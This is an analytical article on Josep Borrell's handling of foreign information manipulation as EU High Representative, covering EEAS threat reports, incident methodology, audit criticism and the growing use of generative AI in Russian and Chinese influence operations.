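# Josep Borrell on AI-enabled disinformation and foreign information manipulation

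## Borrell's office and what foreign information manipulation means

Josep Borrell is a Spanish Socialist politician who served as the European Union's foreign policy chief from December 2019 to the end of November 2024. He had earlier been president of the European Parliament and Spain's foreign minister. Throughout his term he repeatedly addressed attempts by foreign states, above all Russia, to manipulate public debate in Europe and elsewhere. EU officials call this foreign information manipulation and interference, or FIMI. Towards the end of his term the subject came to include generative AI, systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request.

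### What a High Representative can do

Borrell was High Representative of the Union for Foreign Affairs and Security Policy and a Vice-President of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The High Representative speaks for the EU abroad and heads its diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), whose analysts track foreign manipulation. The High Representative can also propose foreign policy measures, including sanctions, but the Council, which consists of ministers from the member states, decides whether to adopt them. Foreign policy decisions normally require unanimity, so one government can block a proposal.

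Borrell's wording reflected the limit when he told Parliament, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, that he would "propose a new mechanism" to sanction those who spread disinformation (Borrell, 2022, *Disinformation*). The Council can also ask for proposals. Ukrinform's *EU to step up response to disinformation* reports that Council conclusions called on the High Representative and the Commission to present options for measures against FIMI actors. In his 2022 speech, Borrell left rules for online platforms to his Commission colleagues, who work inside EU territory, and described his own field as countries outside it.

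### FIMI, disinformation and misinformation

The EEAS (2023), in its first report on FIMI threats, defines FIMI as "a mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that threatens or could harm values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated. State or non-state actors may carry it out, including through proxies inside or outside their own territory.

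Disinformation is an older term in EU policy that describes content. The European Commission's *Action Plan against Disinformation* (2018), issued jointly with Borrell's predecessor, defines it as verifiably false or misleading information created and spread for economic gain or to deceive the public, and that may cause public harm. The definition excludes honest errors, satire, parody and clearly labelled partisan commentary. Misinformation is false or misleading information that people share without harmful intent, though it can still do damage.

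Because foreign information manipulation is "mostly non-illegal", prosecutors cannot deal with most of it. In *Disinformation*, a speech to Parliament in July 2021, Borrell said that manipulating information was not illegal, so a sanctions regime against it would be harder to build than one against human rights violators in Nicaragua. The EU would first have to define what it was punishing and where freedom of information began. Members of Parliament were already calling the whole effort a new McCarthyism. A government that acts against lawful speech needs a reason other than disliking its content.

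The EEAS identifies foreign information manipulation by the actor's behaviour. The actor must deceive or manipulate, but the material itself need not be false. Officials can therefore act against a network of fake accounts without ruling on the truth of each post. Borrell told Parliament in March 2022, "I am not the Minister of Truth." He said the task was to focus on foreign actors who make deliberate, coordinated attempts to manipulate the information environment.

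Suppose a newspaper correctly reports a rise in energy prices, and a foreign government's contractor has hundreds of false accounts share the article until the whole country seems to be discussing it. The article is accurate, so it is not disinformation. The operation is still FIMI, because the accounts mislead readers about who is sharing the article and how many people care about it. The EEAS uses almost the same example.

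On 31 October 2023, Paris residents woke to find about 250 blue Stars of David sprayed on buildings. Anyone who posted a photograph of the stars was sharing something true, but French authorities traced the episode to a Russian operation that used more than 1,000 bots to spread more than 2,500 posts about it. In *Disinformation and Foreign Interference*, Borrell (2024) called it "a textbook example" of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI).

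A citizen who reads that chlorine dioxide cures COVID-19, believes it and passes it on to relatives is spreading misinformation. The claim is false and dangerous, but the citizen does not mean to deceive anyone and is not coordinating with anyone. The EEAS argues that this calls for a different political response from deliberate manipulation. If a foreign agency planted the story, the planting is FIMI, and the citizen has unknowingly helped the operation. The EEAS allows for this when it writes that channels with no known link to a state can serve an operation's aims "intentionally or accidentally".

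The definition relies mainly on the word "manipulative", which the EEAS does not define separately, and the phrase "has the potential to" sets a low threshold for harm. The word "foreign" is also a problem. In July 2021 Borrell cited Brexit as a momentous decision taken after an intense disinformation campaign, and pointed out that "we" had run that campaign inside our own societies, not Putin or Xi. His example would not count as FIMI under the EEAS's later definition. He also conceded that the border between internal and external is sometimes impossible to draw online, and that often nobody knows where a message comes from. This is a serious difficulty for a concept that depends on the actor being foreign, and it explains why the EEAS puts so much effort into attribution, which means establishing who is behind an operation.

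### How analysts build an incident

The EEAS counts incidents. An incident is an action by one or more actors who pursue specific objectives and intend to deceive, and several related incidents can form a campaign. Each incident consists of observables and tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). Observables are concrete pieces of evidence, such as a post, a video or an article, which analysts record by web address or as files. TTPs, a term from cybersecurity, are the patterns of behaviour that connect the observables.

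The EEAS (2024), in its second report, offers a simplified example that starts with a forged document. Set out step by step, it looks like this:

| Step | Observables | What the actor gains |
|---|---|---|
| The actor uploads a forged document to an unknown, newly created website | The web page and the file | A source to point to |
| False accounts on several social media platforms link to it | Each post | The look of a spontaneous discussion |
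| Known aggregator accounts re-share the posts | Each re-share | A larger audience |
| More established sites report on the "discussion" | Each article | Credibility, and distance from the origin |

A tactic is a goal within the operation, for instance making a claim credible. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, such as forging a document, imitating a trusted newspaper or taking over a real person's account. The procedure is the particular combination of techniques across the whole operation. It can be distinctive enough to point to one actor, and the EEAS also treats it as a sign of intent. The definition requires an intent to deceive, which analysts can seldom observe directly, so they infer it from the pattern. A single post from the second row of the table would prove little, but forty posts by week-old accounts, all linking to a website registered the day before, would be hard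 to explain innocently. The last row needs more care because the reporter who writes up the "discussion" may believe it is real. The article is evidence of how the incident spread, but it does not by itself make its author a participant.

The EEAS calls the sequence of these steps a kill chain, a military concept it took from cybersecurity. An actor has to plan, prepare and execute an operation and then assess the result, and defenders who block any one step can stop the rest. In the forged-document case, a platform could remove the false accounts before the aggregators notice them, or a newsroom could check the document before writing about it. Fact-checking the claim afterwards is also an option, but it comes late.

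A 2021 case shows how a campaign can be interrupted early. A shadowy marketing company asked online influencers to present allegations against Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine as their own opinion, without disclosing the sponsorship. Several influencers published the request instead. The EEAS judges that this probably kept the campaign from reaching many people, but adds that the false news and lifestyle websites behind the allegations already existed undetected. It also concedes that societies are more complicated than computer networks. Unlike a blocked password attack, a rumour that loses one channel may still spread through another.

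### From the 2015 mandate to the Strategic Compass

The EU's work against disinformation began more than four years before Borrell took office. In March 2015, a year after Russia annexed Crimea, the European Council (2015), which brings together the EU's heads of state or government, stressed the need to challenge "Russia's ongoing disinformation campaigns" and asked the High Representative, then Federica Mogherini, for an action plan by June. The EEAS set up a small team for this work, the East StratCom Task Force. Its best-known product is EUvsDisinfo, a website with a public database of pro-Kremlin disinformation. The task force had catalogued over 4,500 examples by December 2018, according to the European Commission, and Borrell put the total at about 16,000 in January 2024. These figures count only the cases a small staff found and wrote up, so they are weak evidence of whether the volume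 of disinformation was growing.

The 2018 action plan followed the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury and was drawn up with the European elections of May 2019 in mind. Under the plan, the EEAS's strategic communication budget was to rise from €1.9 million to €5 million, and a Rapid Alert System was to be set up by March 2019. The EEAS's *Rapid Alert System* (2019) describes the system as a digital platform with 28 national contact points, where governments and EU institutions share warnings and analysis and the EEAS acts as facilitator.

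The EU launched its rapid alert system in March 2019, according to the timeline in the EEAS factsheet *Action Plan against Disinformation* (2019). Agence Europe's *Implementation of EU rapid alert system on disinformation* gives Monday 18 March as the day of the launch meeting. Borrell did not become High Representative until December of that year, but in January 2024 he said, "We initiated this platform at the very beginning of my mandate," and added that it would be part of his legacy. He had been more accurate about the wider mandate in *Disinformation* (Borrell, 2023), when he told a conference that it dated from "much before I came to Brussels".

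Borrell could fairly claim to have run the alert system and found uses for it. Viginum, France's agency against foreign digital interference, used it to share its findings on the Stars of David. But in June 2021, a year and a half into his term, the European Court of Auditors' *EU needs to step up its efforts to tame disinformation* (2021) still listed the system among the areas where member states needed to become more involved.

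In the first weeks of the pandemic, Borrell (2020) wrote of "a global battle of narratives", the phrase most closely tied to him, in *The Coronavirus pandemic and the new world it is creating*. He observed that in January the world had seen a local crisis in Hubei, which Chinese officials had made worse by a cover-up, and Europe was sending China medical supplies. By late March, China was sending equipment and doctors to Europe and presenting itself as a more reliable partner than the United States. He saw this as a struggle for influence through spin and the "politics of generosity". "Battle of narratives" is a broader term than FIMI because it also covers a government that openly advertises its aid without deceiving anyone.

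Within a month, on 24 April 2020, The New York Times reported that EU officials had softened criticism of China in a report on coronavirus disinformation by Borrell's own service because they feared the repercussions. The Associated Press (2020) noted that internal emails backed the article, which caused an uproar in Parliament. Borrell (2020), in *Disinformation around the coronavirus pandemic*, denied the accusation before the foreign affairs committee: "We have not bowed to anyone." He said that nobody had changed the report to allay Chinese concerns, and he invited members to compare the EEAS's three published reports, the latest of which named China. Comparing them could show that criticism of China had survived, but not whether an earlier draft had been sharper, as the newspaper alleged.

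Borrell raised the issue in Parliament twice in 2021. In *Foreign interference*, a March speech to Parliament's special committee on the subject, Borrell (2021) described disinformation as an "industrial scale" problem and a hybrid threat, one that mixes political, technical and other means. He promised new instruments against foreign interference and asked for a common methodology and a way to collect evidence systematically across the EU. The speech outlined much of the later FIMI programme.

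In the July speech, Borrell was more candid about the obstacles. The task force's mandate still covered only the east, which left out China, and he wanted the Council to widen it. His staff on the subject would reach about 40. Many of the people responsible were abroad and beyond the reach of any sanction, while others were part of Europe's own politics. Borrell rejected the idea of a ministry of truth, yet in the same passage he said that fighting disinformation essentially meant deciding how to inform people about what is true and what is not. That defines the task by content, a definition he disowned before the same Parliament eight months later, in March 2022. But in that speech he also compared information to supermarket meat, whose quality the buyer can trust, and wanted some kind of guarantee for information as well, which would require somebody to inspect the content.

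By then Russia had invaded Ukraine and the EU had banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from broadcasting. Later that month the Council adopted the Strategic Compass, a plan for EU security and defence up to 2030. Borrell had presented a draft the previous November, warning that Europe was in danger. The Compass listed information manipulation among the threats to European security and provided for a FIMI Toolbox, a set of responses ranging from monitoring and media literacy to regulation and sanctions. It also called for a mechanism to "systematically collect data on incidents", which committed all the member states to the common method Borrell had asked for a year earlier.

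## The 2023 speech, the first EEAS report and the plan to share evidence

The EEAS published its first report on FIMI threats on 7 February 2023, with initial results from the systematic data collection that the Compass had called for eleven months earlier. Borrell presented the report that day at a conference of specialists in Brussels. In his speech he explained why a foreign policy chief should treat manipulated information as a security threat, and he announced a plan for sharing evidence about it.

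### Borrell's argument

Borrell called information "the oil of the engine of democracy" because citizens choose according to what they believe is happening in the world. He argued that if somebody manipulates the information, citizens' choices are biased.

He then argued that Russia does this on an industrial scale. He conceded that lying in wartime was not new and that Goebbels had done it without the internet, but said the intensity, the will and the instruments had changed. He said Russia employed thousands of people on this work, ran it permanently and spent far more on it than Europe spent defending itself. As proof, he cited the 15,000 cases in the EUvsDisinfo database.

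Borrell then turned to security, describing manipulation as one of the weapons Russia was using in its war. His best example was Russia telling people in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia that European sanctions were to blame for the rise in food and energy prices there. A government that believes this may vote differently at the United Nations, and Borrell expected to see the effect there within weeks.

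The EEAS could document the Russian activity. The claim that manipulation changes what people believe or what governments do needs a different kind of evidence, and for that Borrell relied mostly on questions people asked him on his travels. He also spoke of lies and false claims almost throughout, although FIMI need not involve either.

Borrell's only comments on technology were that Russia used "cheap technologies" to fabricate images and videos and created fake websites to impersonate trusted media. He did not mention AI, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT about ten weeks earlier.

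### What the analysts counted

The EEAS called the study a pilot. Its analysts detected and coded 100 incidents between 1 October and 5 December 2022 and collected 993 observables. Russian channels were involved in 88 incidents and Chinese channels in 17, including at least five that involved both. In 60 incidents the main motive was to support the invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine or its representatives were the direct target 33 times, and Borrell and the United States 11 times each.

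The median incident lasted 37 hours, from the first observable sign to the last significant push to spread it. A rebuttal that took two days would have come after more than half of the incidents had ended. The analysts found no response to 80 of the 100 incidents. The other 20 drew 28 countermeasures, half of which were statements by the target denying the claim. Fact-checkers or others debunked the claims in three cases, and only one incident led to the deletion of content.

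These figures depend on how the EEAS chose its cases. It covered only Russia and China, concentrated on its own priority issues, and included an incident only if channels already attributed to one of the two states played a significant part. The 88 incidents therefore do not show that Russia is behind 88% of foreign manipulation. The same caution applies to the finding that diplomatic accounts were the most common means of delivering content. The EEAS suggests that Russia may have turned to its embassies because the EU had sanctioned its broadcasters. This is plausible, but a study that starts from known state channels will find many embassy accounts anyway.

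Six incidents involved impersonation, all connected with the war. Forgers made false covers of the satirical magazines *Charlie Hebdo*, *Titanic* and *El Jueves* to attack Ukraine and its president. A video in the style of Euronews claimed that a German auction house was going to destroy Russian artworks.

The EEAS reports the use of AI in only one of the 100 incidents, an impersonation of the European Security and Defence College, an EU training body. An animated video, narrated by an AI-generated voice, listed the supposed disadvantages of Ukraine's joining NATO, and its makers passed it off as an official college production. A channel with no established link to the Russian state published it first, and channels tied to the state quickly spread it. The deception relied mainly on the college's name, and a human narrator would have worked nearly as well. "Cheap technologies" was a fair description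 of what the EEAS had found. A single case in a pilot sample is weak evidence of how common AI was in late 2022, since analysts can miss a good synthetic image, but it doesn't support the idea that AI was driving Russian operations at the time.

### Where the speech went further than the data

Borrell told the conference that the report presented "clear trends" and confirmed a new wave of techniques. But the EEAS had warned in the report that the evidence was illustrative, covered a limited period and a limited part of the actors' activity, and "should not be used to draw conclusions about general trends". This was also the first sample, so there was no earlier one to compare it with. The analysts did not always follow their own warning. They wrote in the summary that impersonation techniques "become more sophisticated", which is a claim about change over time.

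Borrell went further still on Russia and China, saying that the report documented "worrisome cooperation" between them, whereas the EEAS had written that collusion "exists but is limited". In all five joint incidents, Chinese diplomatic accounts or state-controlled channels first published a cartoon or collage, typically one that accused the United States or mocked the sanctions on Russia. Russian channels later reused it, sometimes in translation. This shows that Russian officials found Chinese material useful, but not that anyone in Moscow and Beijing planned the incidents together.

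The report's background chapter gives Borrell some support. It describes Chinese state media amplifying Russian claims about American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, an example he used in the speech. But the example comes from the EEAS's wider monitoring, not from the five joint incidents, and it too involves one side repeating the other. Later evidence favours the analysts' wording. The EEAS (2026), reviewing its work in 2025, still described the exchange between Russia and China as "largely opportunistic". CHOICE's *Europe's Awakening to the FIMI Challenge*, a commentary on the EEAS's fourth threat report, agrees but adds that the two countries' messages can reinforce each other without any central plan.

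### Common formats and a centre for sharing evidence

The EEAS also wanted to show that many organisations could record incidents in the same way. In June 2022 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, had brought together experts from government, industry and civil society, who agreed on what they needed but had no shared definitions or standards of analysis. For example, a fact-checker in Warsaw and a researcher in Madrid might each hold half of the evidence on one operation and never find out, because one had recorded it in a blog post and the other in a spreadsheet.

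The EEAS proposed to solve this with two existing tools. DISARM is an open catalogue of more than a hundred manipulation techniques, arranged by the stages of the kill chain, so the two analysts can use the same name for the same technique. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a data format from cybersecurity. It breaks an incident into objects, such as an actor, an observable, a technique or a countermeasure, and records the relations between them, for instance that an actor "targets" a country. The EEAS added objects for channels, events, languages and narratives. Because each object is separate, an organisation can contribute a single new technique or website without having investigated the whole operation.

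The analysts used both tools on the 100 incidents and recorded 308 uses of 72 techniques. Two-thirds of those uses were in the preparation stage, which supports the case for acting before publication. However, analysts usually reconstruct the preparation afterwards, from what the actor has published.

Borrell's main announcement was an Information Sharing and Analysis Centre, or FIMI-ISAC, a "central resource" where investigators of manipulation would pool their evidence. He also promised disinformation experts for the EU's delegations, its equivalent of embassies, and argued that the EU had to address people in their own languages instead of relying on English. His office had no power over platforms, so he could only appeal to Twitter, which was reportedly planning to restrict researchers' access to its data, to honour its commitments.

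### The Toolbox and the response framework

In January 2024 the EEAS moved from describing incidents to responding to them. Its second report covered 750 incidents from December 2022 to November 2023. The count was about seven times that of the first report, but the period was about five times as long, and the EEAS attributed its higher detection rate largely to the new method. Borrell's speech was one of the events that triggered the most FIMI cases in the sample, along with the Hamas attack on Israel and the coup in Niger.

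The report sorted the measures in the FIMI Toolbox into four areas: situational awareness, resilience building, disruption and regulation, and external action. The measures include the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Much of the Toolbox already existed, including the Rapid Alert System of 2019, and the EEAS itself calls it a catalogue. In his foreword, however, Borrell presented it as the culmination of new approaches and instruments.

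The newer element was the response framework, a procedure for choosing among these instruments. An organisation assesses its weak points and agrees in advance who will do what. When an incident occurs, it judges the risk and picks a response in proportion, and afterwards it uses what it has learned to prepare for the next one. During an incident the EEAS distinguishes four options. The false video from the European Security and Defence College can illustrate them:

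| Option | Purpose | What it could mean for the video |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Avoid giving the incident more attention | The college keeps quiet while only a few hundred people have seen it |
| Contain | Stop the next step in its spread | The college warns newsrooms and EU delegations before they come across it |
| Minimise | Reduce the visibility of what is already out | A platform removes the video for impersonation |
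| Redirect | Turn attention to reliable information | The college exposes the forgery and publishes accurate material on the subject |

Ignoring an incident can be a reasonable response, because a public denial can bring a failed forgery to the attention of people who would never have seen it. Some of the 80 unanswered incidents in the first report may therefore have gone unanswered for good reason, but the data do not show how many.

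Several of the 2023 plans were carried out. Civil society groups formed the FIMI-ISAC, probably in 2023. The EEAS (2024) gives that date in a summary of the year's work, and the January 2024 report already mentions the centre, although the EEAS review of 2025 gives the founding year as 2024. The EU and the United States agreed on a common standard for exchanging data on FIMI. In November 2023, OASIS, the standards body that maintains STIX, began a project to adapt such formats to disinformation. The French agency Viginum and the technology company Meta published some of their findings in a form that other researchers could reuse.

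Putting the evidence to use took longer. In January 2024 the EEAS admitted that activating responses in a coordinated way "remains a challenge". According to its 2026 review, it set up an internal hub in 2025 to turn analysis into early warnings and action, and the FIMI-ISAC was still becoming an autonomous body. EU delegations monitored the media and rebutted false claims before Moldova's 2025 election, though the EEAS does not say how many delegations had the experts Borrell had promised. The EEAS also based its fourth threat report on the framework, after Borrell had left office.

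### The China dispute and the auditors

The EEAS can lead such a network only if others trust its analysis, and the dispute of April 2020 had damaged that trust. The New York Times had alleged that the service softened a report on coronavirus disinformation. Three days later, Sandra Kalniete, vice-chair of the centre-right EPP Group in the European Parliament, said in a statement that the EEAS had "bowed under Chinese pressure" and demanded a full explanation (EPP Group, 2020).

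Borrell told Parliament that the newspaper had confused two documents. According to Local 10's *Top European Union diplomat denies bowing to China pressure* (2020), he said one was an internal assessment and the other a text for the public website. He acknowledged that Chinese diplomats had complained, and called such complaints "the daily bread of diplomacy". The published text still accused official Chinese sources of a coordinated push to deflect blame for the outbreak. Some members accepted his account, but the Belgian liberal Hilde Vautmans did not, and asked which Chinese official had applied pressure and how. Others demanded to see every version.

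The explanation is possible, since documents for different readers would naturally differ, but only the drafts and the emails could confirm it. Seven weeks later Borrell told Parliament that China had been "much more active" than Russia in spreading disinformation during the pandemic (Banks, 2020, *Josep Borrell singles out China for disinformation campaign against the West*). He was willing to name China by then, but he said this after the row, so it proves little about April. In July 2021 members made a more practical complaint, that the EEAS had no China task force and too few Chinese speakers (European Parliament, 2021). That shortage would also limit how many Chinese incidents its analysts could find.

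The most thorough outside examination is the European Court of Auditors' *Disinformation affecting the EU* (2021), which covers the period up to September 2020. The auditors judged the 2018 action plan relevant but incomplete. The Rapid Alert System had helped governments share information but had never issued an alert, and about a third of the member states accounted for most of the activity. The EEAS's data analysts worked mainly on request and were not regularly involved in the work of all the task forces. The EEAS team replied that it had mainly meant the alert system to build a community of practitioners, and most of those the auditors consulted valued it for that. Ministers welcomed the audit in the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on Special Report No 09/2021* (2021). The shared method of 2023 addressed the auditors' criticism of ad hoc analysis, but it came too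 late for them to assess.

The auditors also questioned EUvsDisinfo. In 2018 the Dutch parliament had censured the project for wrongly attributing Russian disinformation to a Dutch publication, and the auditors found that some of its published cases posed no threat to democracy in the EU. The EEAS maintained that the website was independent and did not express the EU's official position. The auditors doubted that a website inside a diplomatic service could be independent, and asked whether a civil society organisation should run it. Many of the people they consulted, however, credited EUvsDisinfo with making Europeans aware of the problem. Errors in the database matter more, particularly to a newspaper listed by mistake, because Borrell called it "hard evidence" and said that it had helped the EU to impose sanctions.

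### Domestic sources and unmeasured effects

The auditors pointed out that the East StratCom Task Force had a mandate to counter one foreign actor, Russia, rather than disinformation from any source. The concept of FIMI dropped the reference to Russia but is still limited to foreign actors, so Borrell's own Brexit example falls outside it. The EEAS concedes that foreign and domestic manipulation often intersect and that analysts need to look at both to assess the threat. It replies that its mandate covers only foreign actors, but other bodies can apply the same method at home.

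That division of labour is reasonable, because otherwise diplomats would be keeping files on the political speech of EU citizens. But it works only where analysts can tell the two apart. The EEAS could attribute 245 of the 616 channels in its first report to Russia or China, and could not attribute the other 371. CHOICE reports that 65% of the 540 incidents in the EEAS's data for 2025 were still unattributed, although they showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks.

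The larger gap is the lack of evidence about the effect on audiences. The first report's section on effect explains how one might measure it and then lists countermeasures, but gives no figures on how many people saw an incident or changed their minds because of it. The European Court of Auditors had already called measuring impact one of the greatest challenges in the field, and had found that the EEAS task forces did not comprehensively measure the impact of their own work. Borrell said in the speech that EUvsDisinfo's social media channels had reached 20 million people, but that figure does not show whether those people became harder to deceive.

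The EEAS can reasonably answer that defenders who wait until an incident has had its full effect have waited too long. In its second report, it accepted that many individual incidents have limited impact but argued that constant manipulation can erode trust over the years. Such a slow effect is hard to separate from other things that lower trust in institutions, such as inflation or a corruption scandal, and counting incidents cannot separate them. Borrell told the conference that researchers needed to study how manipulation flows through social media and "what are the results". Such studies depend on platform data, so his appeal to Twitter mattered more to his argument than the few sentences he gave it suggest.

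## Artificial intelligence: Borrell's "revolution" and his service's "evolution"

On 23 January 2024 Borrell presented the second EEAS report at a conference in Brussels. He had not mentioned AI a year earlier, but now said it had brought "a real revolution" in how people can manipulate content. He said false information had become much cheaper to produce and much harder to detect, which made the threat to democracies more dangerous. He gave the subject two sentences, then turned to the year's elections.

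In the report, the EEAS called the use of AI in 2023 "an evolution rather than a revolution". Borrell signed the foreword, which does not mention AI.

### Why the analysts saw an evolution

The EEAS found AI-generated media in fewer than 20 of the 750 incidents it studied, or less than 3%, and concluded that AI was "not (yet) the biggest threat", although attackers had been quick to try the new tools. In November 2023 an altered video urged Ukrainians to launch a coup. In late December, after the sample had closed, new accounts posing as Moldovan government channels shared an AI-generated video of President Maia Sandu.

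One reason was cost. Most operations reused existing material such as memes, photographs, screenshots and edited clips. Putting a false caption on an old photograph costs almost nothing, so generating a new one saves very little. It was harder to make the content believable and to make its spread look spontaneous. AI could help with the first, but the EEAS saw no sign that it had solved the second. Coordinated posting by new accounts looks suspicious however good the video is, and platforms can use ordinary anti-spam measures against it.

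The analysts also thought that, in the short term, attackers might gain more from alarm about AI than from AI itself. A fake that few people have seen can reach a wide audience once newspapers report it as the latest deepfake. The EEAS suggested that AI tools might benefit defenders more than attackers, for instance by helping investigators learn to program.

Borrell's remark and the report can both be right, because he was talking about what people can now do with content, while the analysts counted what certain actors had done in one year. New capabilities take time to appear in such counts, and "(yet)" allowed for that. The sample again came largely from known outlets and operations, so the analysts could have missed newcomers with better tools. The report mentions AI-generated audio of politicians in Britain and Slovakia that others had found. The Slovak recording appeared two days before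 an election.

The two accounts are harder to reconcile on detection. Borrell said false information itself had become difficult to detect. The analysts said they could still recognise the operation from the way it spread the material. That helps a platform, but it does little for a Slovak voter who hears a convincing recording two days before the election.

Borrell also had the count of AI cases available but did not mention it in his speech, and none of his examples depended on AI. The images of an alleged Ukrainian chemical incident in Donetsk were older than the incident, the kind of recycling the analysts had described. Borrell said that before the 2023 Spanish election, Russian agents copied the Madrid regional government's website to warn of attacks on polling stations by the defunct terrorist group ETA. He spent longest on the Stars of David in Paris.

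### The Stars of David: the paint and the bots

Borrell described the episode as a single Russian operation, but the evidence about who painted the stars is separate from the evidence about who spread pictures of them online.

The French agency Viginum provided the evidence about the online campaign. It traced the bots to Doppelganger, a Russian operation also called RRN after its website Recent Reliable News. Doppelganger imitates Western media and official websites and spreads the copies through false accounts. The Associated Press' *France blames Russia for an online effort to whip up controversy* (2023) reports that 1,095 bots published 2,589 posts on X in under two weeks. They first posted about the stars on the evening of 28 October, 48 hours before other photographs appeared on X. The French foreign ministry took this as a sign that the network had known about the graffiti before other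 users did.

Operators used bots, which are automated accounts, long before generative AI. Neither the ministry nor Borrell mentioned any AI-generated text or images in this case, and the photographs were genuine. The bots averaged fewer than three posts each, which a simple script could manage. The case supports Borrell's point about speed and industrial methods, but it also illustrates the analysts' point that cheap, familiar techniques were enough.

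Borrell said that Russian responsibility for the painting "has been proved and verified", which went further than France had gone in public. In November 2023, the French Foreign Ministry had blamed Russia only for the activity online, and the police were still investigating whether anyone abroad had organised the graffiti. In its press kit *Russian disinformation* (2024), the ministry still blamed Russia only for spreading and amplifying the images.

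Later reports largely support him. The Local reported that police had arrested a Moldovan couple and that investigators had identified a pro-Russian Moldovan businessman as their alleged handler. France's domestic intelligence agency, the DGSI, believed that the fifth division of Russia's FSB security service had run the operation. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia orchestrates the spray painting of stars of David in Paris* dates that assessment to February 2024, the month after Borrell's speech. He may have known of intelligence that France had not published.

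The evidence is still weaker for the painting than for the bots. The DGSI's view became public through a leaked note and an anonymous source. KCSI's *Strategic vandalism*, an analysis of a later case, reports that French officials suspected the FSB was involved. The Paris prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, said only that somebody living abroad had expressly asked for the graffiti.

Mediapart's *First trial begins over alleged Russian dirty tricks campaign* covers the first French trial over an alleged Russian campaign of this kind, which concerned the red hands that vandals painted on the Paris Holocaust memorial in May 2024. In December 2025, Suc reported in *Documents prove Kremlin role in destabilising operations targeting Jews and Muslims* that the Russian presidential office had directly approved attacks on Jewish sites in France in May 2025. Suc lists the stars as an earlier operation in the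 same series, but the reported approval does not cover them.

Operations that rely on people with paint have continued. In *Graffiti, incendieri și asasinate planificate*, Calmis describes the arrest of two Moldovans in Romania, at the request of France and Lithuania, over coffins painted on walls in Paris and parcels set on fire in Lithuania.

### From fewer than 20 incidents to 147

The third EEAS report covered Borrell's last year in office, though his successor, Kaja Kallas, presented it. It included 505 incidents, 41 of which involved AI. In its fourth report, the EEAS (2026) found "AI-related TTPs" in 147 of the 540 incidents it detected in 2025.

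| Report | Period | Incidents | Incidents with AI | Share | Channels involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | December 2022 to November 2023 | 750 | Fewer than 20 | Under 3% | About 4,000 |
| Third | November 2023 to November 2024 | 505 | 41 | 8% | About 38,000 |
| Fourth | January to December 2025 | 540 | 147 | 27% | About 10,500 |

These figures suggest that Borrell was right about the direction of change. Kallas wrote in her foreword to the fourth report that the use of AI had increased "exponentially" in a year, although comparing two years cannot establish an exponential trend.

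The samples differ a good deal. The Irish Examiner's *Disinformation by hostile states a 'threat to democracies'* gives the 38,000 accounts and channels for the third report. A year later the number of channels fell by almost three-quarters while the number of incidents rose slightly, so the analysts were not watching the same networks in the same way. Events also affect the samples. In 2025, 94 incidents targeted Moldova, and attackers made particular use of AI-generated impersonation videos around its election. The EEAS repeats its earlier warning that the sample is selective.

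The definition also became broader. The second report counted incidents with AI-generated media, while the 2025 category, "AI-related TTPs", can include using AI to translate, rephrase or distribute an existing article. If a contractor ran a Russian state agency's article through a chatbot and published the result in Polish, the incident would fit the 2025 category, but an analyst looking for synthetic images, audio and video in 2023 could easily have left it out.

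However, competent AI-generated text may leave no trace, so analysts have probably missed cases every year, and perhaps more as the tools improved.

The rise from 8% to 27% is still large, and it is consistent with the analysts' descriptions of individual operations. AI use very probably increased, but the rate of increase can't be determined from this table. The count also doesn't show how much AI contributed to each incident, since a forged article with an AI-generated logo could count the same as a cloned voice on which the whole deception depends.

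### What Russian operations do with AI

The synthetic voice in the first report narrated an animated video. By 2025 Russian operations were cloning the voices of real people. One of these operations was Operation Overload, also called Matryoshka, which the EEAS describes as aligned with Russia but has not attributed to a particular organisation. It produced more than 700 videos in 2025, with as many as 20 in a single day. Many carried the branding of real organisations. The operation uses one set of fake accounts to post videos and another to share them.

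Overload's operators also send their fakes to journalists and fact-checkers and ask them to investigate. The French prime minister's defence and security secretariat (SGDSN), Viginum's parent body, describes the method in *Guerre en Ukraine* (2025). Some of the videos combined university logos with imitations of researchers' voices, apparently made with AI. Viginum believes the operators want to discredit fact-checkers and use up their time, and also hope some of the material will reach a large audience. AI is well suited to using up fact-checkers' time because even a poor fake takes a while to check.

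Doppelganger uses AI mainly for text. Its RRN websites published about 15 articles a week in 2025. Many were AI-generated, and people affiliated with a Moscow university wrote others. Before the German election, Russian networks of fake accounts also shared AI-generated pictures of chaos and crime in Germany.

Storm-1516, another operation aligned with Russia, troubles governments the most. Russian actors had used it in 77 campaigns since 2023, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025). It clones voices, fabricates videos and publishes through imitation news sites. In 2025 it created five networks with a total of 453 websites. Its content typically received between 5,000 and 4 million views.

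The EEAS is not entirely consistent about Storm-1516. In its section on AI, it writes that average viewers can easily recognise the operation's AI-generated videos as fake and that the videos have little impact. Later it calls Storm-1516 the only operation in its survey able to generate organic engagement, meaning reactions from real users, and to enter genuine public debate. Both statements could be true if the operation's reach comes from something other than AI. Storm-1516 also films staged scenes, for example of polling stations in Moldova, and in 2025 it relied increasingly on paid influencers.

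Those influencers weaken the analysts' 2024 argument that artificial distribution would give an operation away even if its content became more convincing. A paid influencer has real followers who may share a video sincerely, which can make its spread look natural.

### Chinese operations: more content, few readers

The Chinese cases in the fourth report mostly involve using AI to save labour and hide where content comes from. Spamouflage, a network of false accounts aligned with China, posts on more than 50 platforms. It used to attack dissidents with poorly edited pictures and now also makes AI-assisted videos of them. In one, a dissident appeared to accuse the Spanish government and the NGO Safeguard Defenders of corruption.

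The accounts work in groups. The first poses as dissidents and posts the false allegation. A second posts it in replies to government bodies and similar accounts, and a third adds screenshots and calls for action against the dissident who supposedly made it. Spamouflage also published at least 50 AI-generated cartoons that showed the EU as subordinate to the United States. Almost all the engagement came from its own accounts.

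Falsos Amigos is a group of about twelve websites that look independent but have links to CGTN, China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences. The operators used AI tools to translate and paraphrase CGTN articles so that each site could present them as its own reporting. Investigators found error messages and AI prompts carelessly left on the pages, and the file names of several site icons contained instructions for an image generator. The sites' Facebook pages had thousands of followers, but individual posts got little or no reaction.

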